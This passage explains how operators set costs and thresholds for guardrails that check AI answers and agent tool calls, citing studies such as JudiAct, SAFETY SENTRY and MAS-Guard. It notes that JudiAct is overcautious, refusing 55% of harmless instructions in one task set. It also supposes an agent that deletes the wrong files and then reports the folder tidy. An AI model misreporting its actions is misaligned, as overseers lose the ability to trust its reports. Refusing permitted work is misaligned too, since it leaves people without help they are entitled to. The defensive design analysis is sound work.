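The most direct way to estimate *p* is to have people label a random sample of live answers from each range of scores. If they find 12 harmful answers among 200 that scored between 0.6 and 0.7, the operator can use 6% as *p* for that range instead of the score itself. This works poorly when the harm is so severe that even a small *p* matters, because a sample of 200 is too small to distinguish a probability of 0.1% from zero.

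### What to count as a cost

Kuamr, Birur and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, define three measures that help with setting the costs:

| Measure | Definition | Where it enters the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | The probability that the guardrail accepts harmful text | Harm that the action fails to prevent |
| Lost utility | The average drop in an answer's usefulness after filtering | Mainly the cost of rewriting or redacting |
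| Usability loss | The probability of rejecting safe text, plus the added delay | The cost of blocking good answers, and of running the check at all |

Checking adds an easily overlooked delay to every answer, including those it doesn't flag. In tests on mostly harmless prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took 7.9 seconds per check when it reasoned step by step, which adds up to almost 22 hours of waiting over 10,000 answers. Microsoft's filter took 0.07 seconds per check, or about 12 minutes for the same number of answers, but it did very badly on some attacks. On one set, it had an F1 score of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards both catching harm and avoiding false flags.

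Lowering a single guard's threshold to reduce residual risk usually reduces utility or usability too. Kumar and colleagues conclude that any reduction in residual risk must have this effect, but their own results don't support that conclusion for choosing between guards. Enkrypt AI's guardrail was faster than Guardrails AI's and had a higher F1 score on all ten datasets, so an operator that switched to it from Guardrails AI's could improve everything the study measured. Kumar and colleagues work at Enkrypt AI, so someone else should repeat that comparison. Their main results also report F1 scores and delays, not direct measurements of lost utility.

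### Who sets the costs

An engineer who chooses a threshold also sets a price on harm, perhaps without realising it. If a system shows answers below a probability *t* and blocks them above it, the choice makes sense only if

$$\frac{\text{cost of showing a harmful answer}}{\text{cost of blocking a good one}} = \frac{1-t}{t}$$

The common default threshold of 50% makes sense only if showing a harmful answer is no worse than losing a good one, which is hard to defend for most products.

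The operator is responsible for this choice, but its engineers shouldn't make it alone. A pharmacist knows better than a programmer what a wrong dose can do, and users can explain how a blocked answer affects them. The people most at risk may not be users. Someone whose address a chatbot reveals gets no benefit from the chatbot, and an operator that consults only its customers will give that harm too little weight.

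How disruptive the intervention is also matters. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) notes that more false alarms may be justified when the response is to phone a customer before a large bank transfer than when it is to block routine calls.

An operator that can't quantify harm can set a limit instead, like the exposure ceilings discussed earlier. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a way to do this for a guard that is a language model with written instructions. The operator sets the highest acceptable rate of missed attacks, and software searches for instructions that let through as many harmless requests as possible while keeping the rate under that limit with high statistical confidence.

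Once the operator has decided how serious each kind of error is, it should keep this out of the prompt that asks a model for a probability, because the judgment should affect only the decision. In *When Policies Change Probabilities*, Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026) asked four models how likely each of 400 proposed code changes was to fail a test. The evidence stayed the same, but one version of the prompt made accepting a bad change count ten times as much as rejecting a good one, and gave the matching threshold. The reported probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, although for one model this wasn't clearly more than its normal variation between runs.

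Kudum and colleagues took the probability from the equal-cost prompt and applied the higher cost in ordinary code, which improved decisions for all four models. They tested code review, not harmful text, but the fix is simple enough to adopt anyway.

### A guard with four choices

A single probability may not show why a flag is in doubt. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks where the lift is and attaches a photo showing flames. The danger is clear, so the assistant should warn the user and direct them to a safe exit. If the photo also shows a fire extinguisher with an unreadable label, the assistant has to find out what type it is before recommending it.

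Their guard, JudiAct, has a separate verdict for each situation. It can judge requests or finished answers, with or without images. For a finished answer, the verdicts lead to these results:

| Verdict | When it applies | What the test system did | What the user learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | The answer is fine | Showed it | No notice needed |
| Warn | The answer needs a warning or correction | Rewrote it once | Nothing about the rewrite |
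| Review | A necessary fact is missing, or a rule requires verification | Showed a fixed message | "I need more context before I can safely proceed" |
| Refuse | A rule prohibits the help | Showed a fixed message | "I can't help carry out that request" |

The notices to users are weaker than the verdicts. Neither message discloses that the system wrote an answer and withheld it, and the rewrite restricts the answer without notice. The review message also says that human review may be needed, although the test system had no human reviewer.

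To build JudiAct, He and colleagues trained a small general-purpose model from Alibaba on 20,126 labelled requests and answers. Before giving a verdict, JudiAct writes three short notes: one on the facts, one on the condition that limits the help, and one on the relevant rule. The first stage of training taught it to give correct verdicts, partly by comparing related cases, such as the same photo with two different questions. In the second stage, software replaced one note at a time and rewarded the replacements that led to better judgements.

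The team also built a benchmark, JudiBench, with 5,274 test cases. On finished answers, JudiAct's average F1 score across the four verdicts was 71%, compared with 42% for the model it started from, but its score for "review" was only 46%. People found the verdicts difficult too, with pairs of annotators initially agreeing on 86% of the cases across the whole collection. They disagreed most often between "allow" and "warn".

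He and colleagues then compared what users would receive with JudiAct and with guards that can only allow or refuse. They used nine public benchmarks, with the same model writing every answer. The scores below are for guards that checked finished answers, and higher is better:

| Guard | Preventing harm (five benchmarks) | Helping appropriately (four benchmarks) | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 67% | 72% |
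| Llama Guard 4, two-way | 80% | 68% | 75% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni, two-way | 90% | 62% | 77% |
| JudiAct, four-way | 86% | 69% | 78% |

GuardReasoner-Omni prevented the most harm, but it made the system less helpful than it was with no guard. JudiAct prevented slightly less harm, but the system was slightly more helpful with it than with no guard. JudiAct did better than GuardReasoner-Omni overall, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance.

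The experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of having four verdicts, because JudiAct also had different training. A fairer test would run JudiAct again with only "allow" and "refuse". JudiAct could also be overcautious, refusing 55% of the answers to harmless instructions in one set of physical tasks in homes and workshops.

### When to ask

The expected-cost rule helps explain when to ask the user a question. Suppose replying takes the user 1 unit of effort and settles whether the system's answer would be harmful. The total cost of asking is then 1, which is lower than the expected cost of showing, rewriting or blocking the answer whenever the probability of harm is between 1% and 90%.

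This depends on an honest reply. If half of the people with harmful purposes lie and get the full answer, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 50*p*, which is the lowest of the options only when *p* is between 2% and 2.3%. A system should therefore ask when the user wants it to know the truth, as with the type of fire extinguisher. Asking "Do you plan to hurt anyone?" is nearly useless, because people who do have a reason to lie.

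### When the model can act

For an agent, the check has to run before each action. An assistant with access to a shared folder might delete the wrong files and then report that the folder is tidy. An output check would find nothing wrong with that message, and blocking it would only hide the damage.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, present a guard that does this. Before every tool call, it chooses among executing the action, asking the user, and refusing. It gives each choice a probability, and if refusal is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it calculates

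$$q = \frac{P(\text{execute})}{P(\text{execute}) + P(\text{ask})}$$

and executes the action only if *q* reaches a threshold set by the operator. The thresholds that best balanced the two types of mistake were 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a customer support system. If the guard gives "execute" 60%, "ask" 30% and "refuse" 10%, then *q* is 0.67. The agent would act immediately in the database and the support system, but ask first in the password manager.

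Chen and colleagues describe the refusal step as a safety floor because changing the threshold never overrides it. But the agent refuses only when refusal is the most likely choice. With "execute" at 50%, "ask" at 10% and "refuse" at 40%, *q* is 0.83, so the agent would act in all three services despite a 40% chance that it should refuse. Under the expected-cost rule, an operator would never accept that risk for a high-stakes action. Such split probabilities may be rare, but a limit on the refusal probability would be safer.

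In a test of 1,436 actions, the guard chose correctly 91% of the time. It asked in 5% of the cases where it should have executed the action, and executed in 5% of those where it should have asked. The best general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.7, was right 73% of the time, but unlike the guard, it hadn't been trained on similar cases. On an email service new to both, the guard was right 85% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 was right 81% of the time, while the guard's rate of unnecessary questions rose to 16%.

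An agent can also revise a flagged action. In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026), the agent receives the guard's feedback and either refuses or proposes a different tool call, which the guard then checks. This is equivalent to rewriting an answer and screening it again.

Larger systems may run several checks on the same action, and the checks can disagree. When they do, *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) applies the strictest verdict. From strictest to most lenient, the verdicts are blocking the action, asking the user to confirm it, giving the agent feedback, and allowing the action. With MAS-Guard, the share of attacks that succeeded against an agent running on GPT-5.6 Terra fell from 27.1% to 4.8%. Performance on harmless tasks stayed within the margin of error of the unguarded system.

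The strictest-verdict rule makes sense when the checks look for different problems. If one check finds a stolen password in an email, it doesn't matter that another finds the tone polite. But when several checks judge the same thing, the rule wastes information, because one mistaken flag outweighs any number of correct approvals. With three independent checks that each wrongly block 2% of harmless actions, the system would wrongly block 5.9%. The system should instead combine the results of checks that judge the same thing into a single probability.

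MAS-Guard also can't undo what an outside agent has already done internally. Kachuee and colleagues leave the application's owner to write the policy, so a carelessly written one can still allow harmful actions.

### A leaked phone number

Suppose a customer asks a delivery company's chatbot about a late parcel, and the model writes:

> Your parcel is with Dave, who should arrive by 4 pm. You can call him on 07700 900456.

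The number might be a work number or Dave's private one. Suppose leaking a private number does 50 units of harm, blocking a harmless answer does 10, and hiding a work number does 1. Redaction and blocking both protect Dave, but redaction harms the customer less, so it is always better than blocking. It is also better than showing the number if there is more than about a 2% chance that the number is private.

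IBM's fixed threshold of 0.8 for personal data looks strange by comparison. With calibrated scores, that threshold would make sense only if wrongly hiding a number were four times as bad as leaking one.

The notice can go in the gap:

> [Number hidden because it may be private. You can message the driver in the app.]

"May be" is important because the check doesn't know whose number it is. The customer also gets another way to contact the driver.

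If someone asked where a particular person lives, even "[address hidden]" would confirm that the company has the address. In that case, the system should block the answer and give everyone the same general reply, as with the earlier question about Sam's absence.

### A doubtful medical claim

Suppose a user asks about simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, and the answer includes "You can take it with grapefruit juice." A fact-checking model gives this a 20% chance of being wrong. The operator might use these costs:

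| Action | Cost if the claim is wrong | Cost if it is right | Expected cost at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show | 50 | 0 | 10.0 |
| Highlight | 20 | 1 | 4.8 |
| Block | 0 | 10 | 8.0 |

Highlighting has the lowest cost, but only if the mark prevents 60% of the harm, which is the assumption behind the cost of 20. If the mark prevented only 20%, highlighting would cost 8.8 and blocking would be better. The evidence on whether people act on such marks is mixed, so the operator should test the 60% figure before relying on it.

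A better option is to look up the claim. The standard advice is to avoid grapefruit juice with simvastatin, so a system with access to the patient leaflet could correct the sentence. A rewriter without a reliable source might only replace one guess with another.

The notice for a highlighted claim should explain the doubt and what to do about it:

> We couldn't confirm this sentence. Check the leaflet or ask a pharmacist before having grapefruit juice.

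If the system corrects the claim after displaying it, the notice matters even more, because the user may remember the first version.

The decision changes if the answer tells a particular patient to double their dose. Under the health rule that He and colleagues wrote for JudiAct, a definite personal dosing decision requires review, even with a disclaimer. The system should then withhold the dose and direct the patient to a pharmacist or doctor.

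### A request for dangerous instructions

Suppose a user asks how a nerve agent works, and the model's answer begins to explain how to make one. The check estimates a 5% chance that the answer contains usable instructions. If the operator scores the harm of showing such instructions at 100,000, it should block any answer with a chance above 0.1%, and this one is far above that threshold.

With possible harm this severe, the operator should show an answer only if the probability of harm is below about 1 in 46,000. No ordinary test set can measure a probability that small, so the operator can't depend on the exact score. A fixed policy is more practical. The system blocks any answer that the check links to making the weapon, before the user sees any of it, and the operator accepts that many of these blocks will be mistakes.

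The system can still help with the harmless part of the question. It could write a new answer about how nerve agents affect the body and how doctors treat exposure, then screen that answer too. The model writing the new answer should receive only the question, because a model that also received the dangerous draft might keep some of its details.

The notice should acknowledge the block without accusing the user:

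> An automatic check withheld part of our answer under our chemical weapons policy. The check can be wrong, and you can ask us to review it.

The notice shouldn't reveal which sentence or ingredient triggered the check, because that would help someone get around it. A toxicologist who receives this notice learns that a restriction exists, why it applies and how to challenge it. Someone trying to make the weapon also learns that they triggered the check, but still doesn't have the instructions.
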